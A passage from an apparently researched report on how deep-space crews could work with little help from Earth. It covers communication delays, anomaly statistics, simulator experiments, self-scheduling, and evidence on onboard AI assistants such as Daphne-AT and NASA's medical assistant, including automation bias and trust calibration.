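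For that, researchers need simulators. They could take one set of faults and assign each run at random to software alone, to a crew alone, or to a crew with mission control. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the recovery rates of the two groups being compared. The 7.84 gives researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one that does not exist. To tell a 95 percent recovery rate from a 90 percent one, they would need about 430 runs in each group. If every crew flew 20 runs, that would take 22 crews, and more in practice, because runs by the same crew are not independent.

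Many of the simulator runs should contain no fault, or only a false alarm, so that researchers can also count how often crews take over from software that is working correctly. Famous flights provide almost no evidence about this, but researchers can measure it directly in a simulator if the crews don't know which kind of run they are flying.

A simulator can only reproduce faults that its builders have thought of. Before Starliner flew, Wilmore practised manual approaches with a controller in the simulator on Saturday mornings, but they never tried losing four thrusters that all pointed the same way.

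## What crews can do when contact with Earth is delayed

When mission control recovered Starliner's thrusters, controllers could count to three and learn at once whether the crew were ready. At Mars, the same exchange could take 44 minutes. How much this delay matters depends on how often crews urgently need help that nobody planned for, and how much of that help they could provide themselves.

In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center found 362 anomalies in the records of Apollo's 11 crewed missions and classed 35 as significant. A significant anomaly had to affect a critical system such as power, use up an essential resource such as air, or have an unknown cause, no set procedure and perhaps little time before it took effect. The International Space Station had 33 significant anomalies between 2002 and 2019.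 Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, put the station's average at 1.7 a year, with 3 or 4 a year when it was new.

Alarms are much more common. Vera counts 660 station alarms that called for immediate action by the crew or the ground, about 29 a year. Most faults in flight already have a prepared response, so only a small minority are hard to handle.

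They would still be likely on a long voyage. If such faults strike at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

At the station's average rate, the chance of at least one such failure is 13 percent in a month and over 99 percent on a three-year trip to Mars. A crew could expect about five on that trip, or 9 to 12 if a new spacecraft kept failing at the station's early rate. These figures are rough. A Mars ship would be smaller than the station, with fewer parts to fail, but it would also go years without a delivery of spares.

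Crews relied heavily on ground controllers' expertise during a significant anomaly on 10 of the 11 Apollo missions, according to Buckland and colleagues. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute of flight, setting off alarms throughout the electrical system and scrambling the data sent to Earth. One controller recognised the pattern because he happened to have seen it in a test. The crew switched one unit to its other power source, and the readings returned.

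About four hours before Apollo 14's landing, controllers noticed that the lander's computer had registered an abort command that nobody had given. They asked the crew to tap the panel around the abort button. The command cleared, which suggested that loose metal was shorting the switch. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the command. Their simulated lander crashed several times before they got the procedure right. The crew carried out the steps by hand during the descent.

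Could the ground have done this for a crew at Mars? Suppose controllers need *k* round trips of messages to solve a problem. With signal delay *d*, working time *w* and time to effect *T*, as before, their help arrives in time only if

2*dk* + *w* < *T*.

At the longest Mars delay, the tapping test and the new procedure would have taken two round trips, or 88 minutes. That would have left about two and a half hours for the programming, which might have been enough. On Apollo 13, controllers believed that the last working fuel cell would run out in 18 minutes, but at the same Mars delay even an instruction sent at once would have taken 22 minutes to reach the crew.

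NASA gave crews neither the data nor the training for this work, because controllers had both. The record therefore does not show that crews are incapable of it.

### The risk that a crew cannot keep the spacecraft working

NASA tracks about 30 risks to people in space, and all but one concern harm to the astronauts' ability to function. The exception is the risk that the crew will be unable to keep the spacecraft working. NASA gives this risk its highest rating, red, for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days. On shorter lunar missions, it expects ground controllers to manage most faults. NASA has since renamed the risk, and its page *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, updated in September 2025, attributes the risk to the loss of "the current level of ground support".

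A crew of four cannot replace the support of engineers on Earth by studying harder before launch. Vera describes one meeting about a station fault where about 44 engineers had a combined 747 years of relevant experience, an average of 17 years each.

*Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) rejects the idea of "MCC in a box", a computer on board that would replace the Mission Control Center (MCC). Wu and Vera expect that a spacecraft could carry only some of the center's capabilities and that the crew would have to supply the rest. They draw on a 2018 meeting of 59 specialists, who concluded that the intelligent software of the time could solve only problems similar to past ones. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the specialists also identified a problem that more knowledge on board would not fix, which is that sometimes the necessary information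 exists and nobody recognises that it applies. When lightning struck Apollo 12, a controller recognised the strange numbers because he had seen them before in a test. If he had been off duty, the test records alone might not have helped.

*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) uses a real failure on the International Space Station to examine what a Mars crew would face. In 2013, the pump in one of the station's two external cooling loops shut down because the fluid was too cold. The second loop could not cool everything, so some critical equipment was in danger of overheating. Controllers restarted the pump while colleagues worked out what to switch off, and the crew carried on with their normal day. About half an hour later, the ground teams realised that the loop was still too cold and began to investigate a valve. Finding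 and fixing the fault took 12 days of round-the-clock work and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

On the way to Mars, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms themselves. Two would restart the pump, one working and one checking, while the other two decided which equipment to shut down. Controllers would see the first alarm after 20 minutes, and their advice on restarting the pump would arrive after 40. If events ran at the 2013 pace, the crew would already have restarted the pump and found that this had not worked. They would now need advice about the valve, but controllers would not yet know that.

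Controllers would also be reluctant to operate the valve from Earth, because they would be sending commands without knowing its present state. They could still do slower work, such as searching the valve's manufacturing records, which a busy crew of four could hardly take on. This scenario is a reconstruction that nobody has tested with a crew. Parisi and colleagues note that few experiments have combined an urgent, complicated fault with the longest Mars delay.

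### Tests in a mock spacecraft

The most carefully controlled experiment took place in May and June 2012 in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock spacecraft at Johnson Space Center in Houston. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes four crews of four, each led by an astronaut who had flown in space. The other crew members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. Eight controllers supported them from the ground.

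Each run lasted two hours and contained 12 tasks, such as filling a water tank and photographing the outside of the habitat for meteor damage. Nothing went wrong in some runs, while in others a valve stuck open and a power converter later failed, or a crew member fell ill. None of the causes was obvious at first. The researchers analysed five runs with a signal delay of 50 seconds and five with 300 seconds, then repeated all ten with new tools. In the first set, the crew and ground team could communicate only by voice, and the procedures were static documents. In the second, they could also send text messages and follow each other's progress through electronic procedures, and conventional software diagnosed some faults and suggested what to do.

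Crews completed only about one task fewer with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay, and the new tools made no clear difference to the number completed. Crews also rated their workload from 1 to 10, where anything above 3 is too high to be satisfactory. With the old tools, the longer delay raised the average rating from 3.25 to 4.1. With the new tools, the average did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

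The crews' comments suggest why. While they waited for an answer, they started another task, which left them more unfinished jobs to remember. One participant wrote down details from each report in case Houston asked for a repeat minutes later. With the new tools, both sides found it easier to coordinate their work and talked less, even when the researchers counted text messages as speech.

Controllers benefited less clearly. They liked seeing which step the crew had reached, but some found they had more to watch. Their workload still tended to rise with the delay.

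Practice might explain part of the improvement. Each crew did all its runs with the old tools first, so it knew the habitat and the tasks better by the time it used the new ones. Giving half the crews the new tools first could have separated the two effects. The test also introduced several tools at once, so it cannot show how much each one helped.

### A few seconds near the Moon

The habitat tests included delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds, but the researchers could not separate the effects of those delays from the effects of training. This limitation matters for lunar missions because replies from a crew on the Moon may take longer than the signal's travel time alone. Parisi and colleagues expect round trips of 5 to 14 seconds on the Artemis missions, compared with about 3 on Apollo, because NASA's Deep Space Network, the system of antennas that would carry the messages, adds extra delays.

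A signal delay of 6 seconds each way is arguably long enough to stop controllers from correcting mistakes as they happen. During Apollo 16, controllers watching a moonwalk on video saw loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other astronaut to secure them before they snagged. With the delay, controllers would have seen the straps 6 seconds late, and their warning would have taken another 6 seconds to arrive.

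Delays would disrupt urgent conversations most. As the Apollo 13 crew prepared the lunar module as a lifeboat, the capsule communicator dictated a shortened procedure while answering questions from all three men. If they had needed 50 exchanges, a 3-second round-trip delay would have used up two and a half of the 18 minutes they had, and a 14-second delay would have used up nearly 12.

Some evidence suggests that delays of a few seconds do little harm. After a run with a 5-second delay, Rex Walheim, an astronaut who commanded one of the habitat crews, wrote that the delay "doesn't impact ops much", according to NASA's *The Planning Science behind The Autonomous Mission Operations Research Project* (2012). Frank and colleagues also mention a study in which delays of up to 5 seconds did not worsen ultrasound images taken by untrained people under expert guidance. But no equipment had failed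 during Walheim's run, and someone holding an ultrasound probe can keep still until the next instruction arrives. Short delays probably matter little when the crew can pause, but much more when they are about to make a mistake or are running out of power. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, a NASA laboratory study, addresses this gap in the evidence by testing signal delays of roughly 4 to 12 seconds.

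### Working without the ground on the station

The habitat was on Earth, and its crews could walk out. Two experiments took place on a real spacecraft, the International Space Station, where researchers had less control over conditions.

In the first, astronauts managed a water analyser and the station's laptops with help from conventional software. Frank, Iverson and colleagues explain how they judged the results in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*. Each week the crew recommended work to be done on the analyser two weeks later, such as calibrating it or replacing a part. After each water test, the crew decided whether the machine had worked properly and whether the amount of carbon in the water was normal. The software offered its own answers, which the crew could overrule. The researchers then compared the crew's recommendations with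 what flight controllers had independently requested.

Together, the crew and the software managed the analyser successfully 88 percent of the time. That is encouraging for a job that normally belongs to specialists, but it would be too low for urgent faults. A crew with an 88 percent chance of handling each fault correctly would have only a 53 percent chance of handling five correctly. The combined figure also does not show how much the astronauts contributed. They had days to decide, the ground could have corrected any mistake, and the laptops were not critical to safety. The 88 percent does not cover the laptops, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare with the crew's decisions about them.

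The other experiment delayed conversation between the station and the ground. Kintz and Palinkas (2016), in *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, studied three astronauts and 18 people in mission support during ten tasks. In four of the tasks, researchers delayed all voice, text and video by 50 seconds each way. They did not delay the station's data or commands, so controllers could still see a fault and act on it immediately. NASA's operations managers had suggested 50 seconds as long enough for the study and short enough to be safe.

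I-Connect007 reported that the participants' mood fell during the tasks with a delay, and that crew members became frustrated when they needed an answer quickly. The comparison with normal tasks is weak, however, because only the weekly cleaning was done both with and without a delay. The other delayed tasks were maintaining a spacesuit, loading rubbish into a cargo ship and replacing a piece of research equipment.

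One astronaut said, "I didn't want to like this research project, but I did like it." Still, the astronauts wanted more delayed tasks, and ones that needed more conversation with the ground. They also suggested including emergencies, though some thought simulators on Earth would be a better place for further studies.

### When messages cross

In ordinary conversation, people know what "yes" refers to because it follows the question. When there is a long delay, other messages can arrive between a question and its answer. Suppose signals take five minutes each way and, at noon, an astronaut asks whether to open a valve. At 12:03, before the question reaches Earth, Houston asks for the pressure in a tank. At 12:06, Houston answers the valve question with "Yes, go ahead."

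At 12:08 the crew receive a request for the tank's pressure. They find that it is high, report it and ask whether to vent the tank. Three minutes later they hear "Yes, go ahead." Houston will not hear their question about venting until 12:13, so this must be answering an earlier message. The crew may still take it as permission to vent, and could empty the tank by mistake even though everyone heard each message correctly.

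Even when nobody confuses two answers, the crew and controllers gradually form different pictures of the spacecraft. The crew know what they have just done, while controllers know only what the crew had done when they sent the last message to reach Earth. Parisi and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that in fast-changing situations the two pictures "can and will diverge rapidly".

A few habits would have prevented the confusion over the tank. Each message could begin with a number, a topic and the time, and each reply could name the message it answers. Houston would then have said, "Answering message 12, about the valve: yes, open it." The sender could also say what will happen if no reply arrives. Controllers know they have time to check if the crew write that they will leave the tank alone until they hear from Houston, and they know how long they have to object if the crew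 say they will vent it at 12:30.

Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, designed separate communication protocols for voice and text to counter the problems that delay causes. The two media need different rules because a spoken message disappears unless someone writes it down, while a text message stays on the screen but may go unread. They tested the protocols in several studies, including a laboratory experiment in which 24 teams of three worked together remotely on computer tasks.

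Marquez reports in *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions* that text has generally been easier to manage than voice in simulated missions with a delay. She describes Mission Log, a chat program that NASA built for delayed communication. It shows when a message will arrive and the earliest time a reply could come back. Without these times, an astronaut who had heard nothing for eight minutes might think that Houston was ignoring a question it had received only three minutes before. The sender can also mark a message as urgent, and the receiver can acknowledge it. Teams used Mission Log with delays of 5 and 15 minutes in simulated Mars missions, in which scientists explored lava fields on Earth.

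Texting does not suit every job. An astronaut with both hands inside a machine cannot easily type, and the researchers reserved texting for non-urgent messages in the 2012 habitat tests.

Most of this research has studied crews, but controllers find delay difficult too. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) describes a 21-day simulated mission, part of which had a signal delay of 20 minutes. Controllers finished every task when they could talk to the crew in real time. With the delay, they left unfinished 12.5 percent of routine tasks and 33 percent of tasks involving a problem. They also made mistakes on six record forms, compared with one in real time, and rated their workload higher, but their stress did not change significantly.

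The percentages could come from as few as 30 delayed tasks, six of which involved a problem, so the true rates could be quite different. Some tasks may have needed more message round trips than the time allowed. *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines data from the station and from simulated missions of up to 520 days, and proposes a protocol to help controllers remain useful members of the team.

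### Crews that plan their own work

A crew could spend less time waiting for instructions from Earth by planning its own day. If a pump repair takes two hours longer than expected, astronauts on the International Space Station can ask Houston what to postpone, but a crew at Mars would have to wait for the answer or guess.

Planning is difficult because tasks constrain one another. Two experiments may need the same power supply, and exercise may have to come before a medical test. Marquez and her colleagues have spent more than ten years developing Playbook, a program in which astronauts drag tasks from a list onto a timeline. Crews first used it in simulated missions, including some in an undersea laboratory.

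NASA then tested self-scheduling on the International Space Station. An astronaut completed five exercises, starting with planning a made-up day and ending with planning real work two days ahead and carrying it out. This was the first time an astronaut in space had scheduled their own work. Playbook, the scheduling software, was easy to learn but needed better ways to display the station's complicated constraints. The experiment also created a lot of extra work for ground staff, probably because so many of them had to fit their plans around a schedule they had not written.

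In laboratory experiments, novice planners worked less efficiently and made worse plans when more of the tasks had constraints. They also understood the plan less well when a constraint linked two tasks, such as requiring one to follow the other, than when it affected only one. This matters most after a failure, when crews have the least time to plan. Losing a cooling loop, for example, could force a crew to move a dozen linked tasks at once.

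Marquez's team has added three aids to Playbook. One marks the times when a task is not allowed, another suggests how to fix a plan that breaks a rule, and the third moves linked tasks together. NASA has used them in four 45-day missions in a Houston habitat, each with a crew of four. The crews had to plan four of their days and could choose to plan more, which lets researchers see whether people still want to do the planning after trying it.

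Crews can plan their own work without setting its goals. Mission control could decide what a Mars crew should achieve in a month and let the crew choose the order of the work. Mission control would then keep much of its authority, and the crew would not have to send as many questions to Earth.

### What must work without Earth

Clause 5.2.10 of NASA's deep-space rules already requires that a spacecraft be able to operate, without communication with Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. Bayt calls this operation "autonomous-from-Earth", but designers can meet the requirement by assigning the work to the crew, to software or to both.

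A life-support system must keep supplying air when the radio link is lost, and the crew must be able to switch to the backup fan without a command from Houston.

Each programme decides how far to extend this independence to emergencies and aborts. NASA's goal is to cover all of them, but the goal is not binding. Each programme also decides how far to go beyond independence from Earth's communications and systems, towards making critical functions fully independent of outside control. A lander and a habitat could therefore both comply while giving their crews different amounts of control in an emergency.

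The clause is clearer about operating equipment than about understanding it. In the 2013 cooling failure, a crew able to command the pump and valves without Earth might still not have known why the loop was cold. Another clause, 5.2.9, requires that people be able to use data on the condition of critical systems to resolve problems during and after the mission, but it does not specify that the crew must be able to do this alone. Designers could satisfy both clauses and still leave diagnosis to specialists on Earth, unless the programme counts diagnosis as one of the functions needed to keep the crew alive.

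The exception for slow hazards is also less useful on Mars missions. Near the Moon, a crew with a failing life-support system and two weeks of air could leave in another vehicle and be home within days. Vera points out that a crew more than three or four weeks into a voyage to Mars would need about a year to get back. Even with a return vehicle, that crew could not safely leave a problem with a two-week limit to Earth, because they would still have to live in the vehicle for the rest of the trip home.

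## How well AI assistants work with crews

A Mars crew might turn to an onboard AI assistant if Earth could not diagnose a fault in time. An accurate assistant does not always make its users more accurate, because they may misunderstand or ignore good advice, or follow bad advice. To test whether an assistant helps, as supporters of advice-only AI assume, researchers have to give people similar faults with and without it. A group at Texas A&M University has done this with Daphne-AT, an assistant for faults in life-support equipment.

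### Diagnosing faults with Daphne-AT

Daphne-AT compares readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels with their normal ranges. When a reading leaves its range, the program looks for a known fault that fits the pattern and shows the crew the procedure for fixing it. It finds faults and procedures in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about components, faults and procedures. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the graph has several hundred entries, mostly from procedures NASA wrote for its mock spacecraft. This part of Daphne-AT is conventional software. Early versions also used templates written by engineers to answer questions, but Daphne-AT now uses a language model for that.

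Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested 12 people with an average age of 25 and a background in science or engineering (*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*). Each person tried to fix ten faults in a virtual copy of the mock spacecraft, five with Daphne-AT and five without it.

| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
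| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Awareness of the situation | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

The *p* column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if Daphne-AT had no effect. Chance alone would rarely produce the improvements seen in faults resolved and workload, but the improvement in awareness is uncertain. Texas A&M Engineering reports that participants also worked faster with the assistant. More than 70 percent of them considered it reliable and trustworthy.

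The next tests took place in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days at a time. The participants included engineers, pilots and nurses. Each participant worked on six faults individually, three of them with Daphne-AT. Each crew then worked on six harder faults together, again using the assistant for half. After the first mission, in late 2021, project leader Daniel Selva and colleagues wrote that "all results so far" showed significant improvements. Over the whole study, however, Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long people took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Selva told This Week in Space (2025) that the large benefit seen in the laboratory had not appeared in HERA.

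HERA could have missed a smaller benefit. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, counts 16 participants over four missions. (Texas A&M Engineering gives eight crews of four, perhaps because it includes a second HERA study.) When 16 people each work with and without an assistant, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average benefit of about

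2.8 / √16 = 0.7 standard deviations,

where the standard deviation measures how much the benefit varies from person to person. Judging by its *p*-value, the laboratory gain in faults resolved was about 1.2 standard deviations. HERA would probably have revealed a benefit that large, but might well have missed one half the size.

Selva suspects that the baseline without Daphne-AT was harder to beat in HERA. In the laboratory, people working without the assistant had an unfamiliar manual of about ten pages, while those in HERA had a one-page emergency chart, based on those used for the International Space Station, that matched each pattern of readings to a cause and a procedure. The HERA crews also had more experience and far more training than the laboratory participants. When a fault is on the chart, the chart may be as good as an assistant, or quicker.

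He expects Daphne-AT to be more useful for complicated or unknown faults. That is plausible but unproven, and it does not seem to have clearly helped with the harder faults in HERA's group sessions either. Most of the faults came from NASA's existing simulator, so they already had written procedures. Specialists at a 2018 meeting summarised by Wu and Vera were more worried about faults that have no established response and must be handled before Earth can help. A fair test of an assistant for Mars would use such faults and give the other group the best chart available.

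Language models have barely been tested this way. Selva said in August 2025 that they had almost solved the problem of talking to a computer but could not yet reason well enough to replace mission control. Their reasoning has improved a lot since then, but the triage prototype that replayed the 2015 ammonia alarm completed only one scenario, and no published study seems to have compared crews diagnosing unfamiliar spacecraft faults with and without a language model.

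### NASA's medical assistant

Medicine is another field in which a crew may need an expert who is too far away. NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which began as a joint project with Google, is meant to help the crew member in charge of medical care, who may not be a doctor. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents with roles such as nurse, laboratory technician and imaging specialist, plus a manager. They would draw on vital signs, ultrasound images, drug databases and measurements of the cabin air. This learned system advises the medical officer, who makes the decisions and treats the patient.

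Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*, gave a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model a type of exam used in medical schools. Examiners mark each part of a student's encounter with a simulated patient. The chatbot covered the patient's history, the physical examination, the possible diagnoses and a plan of care. It scored 88 percent for an ankle injury, 80 percent for ear pain and 74 percent for flank pain, which can be a sign of a kidney stone.

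These figures are exam marks, although press reports called them diagnostic accuracy. The chatbot that scored 74 percent could have named the right condition in all three cases and lost marks for questions it left out, so its score does not mean that it would misdiagnose one patient in four. Garcia and colleagues give a range of 77 to 88 percent and call it accuracy compared with a physician, which does not quite match Nelson and colleagues' marks.

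Three doctors marked the answers: an anaesthesiologist, an obstetrician and a specialist in internal medicine who had also been an astronaut. The third was probably David Hilmers, a co-author who flew on the Space Shuttle, so the judges may not all have been independent of the project. Nelson and colleagues report strong agreement between the judges, with pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.9996. But a correlation shows only that two judges' marks rise and fall together, so one judge could mark every answer 20 points lower than the other and the correlation would still be perfect. If the researchers calculated these figures from just three total scores, one for each case, a correlation of 0.74 could easily arise by chance.

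The exam also tested the chatbot without a crew, so it did not measure how well a crew would do with the chatbot's help. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in about 95 percent of test cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people without a model. Some users left out important details, and others did not act on what they were told. A trained medical officer should do better, but to find out by how much, NASA would have to give officers the same cases with and without the assistant.

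The 2025 prototype relied on computers reached over a network, which would be of little use on the way to Mars. NASA has since moved the assistant to local hardware, a replica on Earth of a computer aboard the International Space Station. According to Red Hat, which supports the software, the assistant runs one kind of model for text and another for images. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the assistant was still in testing in June 2026, with a demonstration to NASA's leaders to follow.

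The exam marks may not apply to this version. To fit the assistant onto a portable computer, Garcia and colleagues had switched from a model with 70 billion parameters, or internal numbers, to one with 24 billion. They found that modestly sized models gave accurate and concise answers, but NASA would need to repeat the exam on the model it intends to fly. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology*, adds that the assistant has worked with a hand-held ultrasound scanner in a simulated mission. Le calls the demonstration a success but gives no figures for how often the scans or the diagnoses were right.

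### Assistants that have flown

The assistants that astronauts have used in orbit did simpler work. In June 2005 John Phillips tried Clarissa, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center, on the International Space Station. It read procedures aloud one step at a time and went to the next step on a spoken command, so an astronaut could keep both hands on the equipment. Clarissa had a vocabulary of a few hundred words and made no recommendations of its own.

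Alexander Gerst used CIMON, a floating ball with a screen for a face, on the International Space Station in November 2018. Airbus and IBM built the assistant for the German space agency. It recognised Gerst, showed him instructions for an experiment, took video and played a song he liked, but then had trouble moving on from the subject of music. Its speech software ran on computers in Germany, so conversation depended on a fast link to Earth.

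In 2025 China connected its Tiangong station to Wukong AI, an assistant based on a language model. One part of the assistant runs on board and another on the ground. Chinese state media reported that it answered the crew's questions and helped them prepare for a spacewalk.

These demonstration flights showed that astronauts could talk to a program in a noisy cabin and get a useful reply, but none seems to have produced a published comparison of errors or working time with and without the assistant. The HERA results suggest that a crew that completes a spacewalk after consulting an assistant might have done just as well with a checklist.

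Speech is harder for an assistant to understand in a habitat than in a laboratory. Daphne-AT had a voice interface at first, but Dutta, Josan and colleagues dropped it from the HERA study, as they explain in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (2022). Speech recognition became much worse, probably because of echoes. The program also confused "two", "to" and "too". People holding hardware needed a way to start a conversation without touching anything, which the first version lacked.

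### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

People sometimes accept wrong advice from an AI assistant or reject correct advice. Nobody seems to have published rates of either mistake for astronauts in flight, so the best figures come from simulated flying.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a set of reliable gauges. Half of the students also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions, and they knew it could be wrong. When the computer failed to mention an event, these students missed it about 41 percent of the time, while students without the computer missed the same events about 3 percent of the time. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

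The opposite mistake, ignoring true warnings, is common when an assistant raises too many false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine people in ten responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If only a quarter of an assistant's warnings are true, a crew behaving this way would respond to a quarter of them. Unless the crew could tell true warnings from false ones, they would ignore three-quarters of the real faults.

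Some people are also slow to trust any assistant. Selva told This Week in Space that the airline pilots in HERA tended to be more reluctant than others to use Daphne-AT, and that at least one of them was also the mission's commander. He thought they felt responsible and wanted to keep control. Daphne-AT was nearly always right in those tests, so the pilots had few bad recommendations to guard against. On a real spacecraft, the same caution might keep a crew from following one.

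A simple calculation shows when each mistake matters most. Suppose an assistant is right about 90 percent of faults and the crew alone would be right about 60 percent. The crew accept 80 percent of its right advice and 30 percent of its wrong advice, and work out the fault themselves whenever they reject it. They end up with the right answer

0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 87 percent

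of the time. That is much better than working alone but slightly worse than accepting everything, which would give 90 percent. If the assistant were right only 60 percent of the time, the same crew would reach 72 percent, better than either could do alone. So a crew's judgement adds most when the assistant is mediocre, and rejecting right advice becomes the more expensive habit as assistants improve.

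This assumes that the crew handle the faults the assistant gets wrong as well as they handle any others, which may be optimistic. It also treats all errors as equally serious. If accepting wrong advice could vent the cabin, while rejecting right advice would delay the crew by an hour, they should accept many such delays to avoid one bad command.

Trust questionnaires cannot show whether people trust an assistant at the right times. Josan reports average trust scores of 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for people working alone in HERA and 30.6 for the same people working in groups. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap between the laboratory and HERA could easily be chance. Even a clear gap would not show which group was better at spotting bad advice.

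One experiment did vary the quality of the advice. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, randomly assigned 30 people to a version of the assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy affected how well people diagnosed faults and how confident they were, but had no significant effect on their trust in the assistant. That would be worrying if it held for crews, because people should trust a poor adviser less. But each group had about ten people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Selva has also described seeing trust rise and fall as Daphne got answers right or wrong, which can happen within a session even if the groups' average levels of trust are similar.

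### How an assistant should communicate

Much published advice on this subject comes from interviews with specialists and from what people say they would like. Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, combined interviews, earlier research and prototype tests for single-pilot airliners and deep-space missions. They report that people preferred an assistant with human-like conversation, social skills and gestures. But Tokadlı and Dorneich also cite research suggesting that people expect more of a machine that seems human, and trust and use it less when it disappoints them. A plain voice may therefore be safer, because people would expect less of the assistant.

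The evidence that a message's timing matters is stronger. In *Trust and etiquette in high-criticality automated systems* (2004), Parasuraman and Miller had people diagnose engine faults in a flight simulation with help from a program that was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. One version interrupted people and hurried them along, while the other waited until they had finished what they were doing. People made better diagnoses with the version that waited, and they did almost as well when it was right 60 percent of the time as they did with the interrupting version that was right 80 percent of the time.

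Waiting is sensible only if the fault leaves time for it. An assistant could use the time to effect to choose when to deliver a message. It could interrupt at once if the crew must act within minutes, wait for the end of the current step if they have an hour, and put the rest in a list. Sorting messages this way follows from the experiment, but nobody seems to have tested particular cut-off times with a space crew, so experts still have to judge what they should be.

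An assistant should also show a confidence estimate and update it as the evidence changes. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly a simulator with a program that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the program's updated confidence estimates had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was making things worse.

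Numerical likelihoods seem to help people more than verbal ones, at least when they come with reasons. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with Daphne. In one session Daphne gave verbal likelihoods, and in the other it gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the numbers with justifications helped them most in those cases. Daphne gave the numbers and justifications together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

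An assistant's confidence ratings are useful only if they are roughly accurate. Of the diagnoses it rates at 70 percent, about 70 percent should be right. A language model that makes up a plausible percentage could mislead a crew more than one that gives none. Checking the ratings takes many faults, and engineers would have to simulate most of them. With 100 diagnoses rated at 70 percent, even an assistant with accurate ratings could by chance be right anywhere from 61 to 79 times.

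The evidence about explanations is mixed. In the experiment with 30 people, participants diagnosed more faults correctly and trusted the assistant more when it explained its recommendations. But HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a medical study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians resisted wrong advice better when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Seeing an explanation before forming their own view also made people rely on the AI more.

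These results can both be true because a good explanation makes advice more persuasive, which helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong. The medical study proposes that people commit to a first guess before they see the AI's answer. On a spacecraft, the assistant could show the readings, ask an astronaut for the most likely cause, and only then give its own ranking and reasons. That might take a minute or two, which a crew could spare for a slow leak but not for a fire. Nobody appears to have tried this with astronauts, and committing to a first guess could also make them reluctant to abandon it.

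Aviation has long required readbacks, in which the listener repeats an instruction so that the speaker can correct it. Readbacks miss some errors because speakers sometimes fail to notice that the repeated version is wrong. Only aviation practice and expert opinion support using them with AI assistants in space, but the trouble with "two" and "to" in HERA makes the rule sensible. An assistant could repeat any number or valve name it hears before using it, and ask the astronaut to read back a step that would be hard to undo, such as closing the valve on loop A rather than loop B. If it asked for a readback of every step, astronauts would soon give them out of habit and nobody would listen.

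An AI assistant's wording needs the most care when data are missing. Dutta and colleagues describe readings that could mean either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. The first version of Daphne-AT could not use the crew's own observations, so in 2022 the team was building one that could ask an astronaut to look at the filter and then revise its diagnosis.

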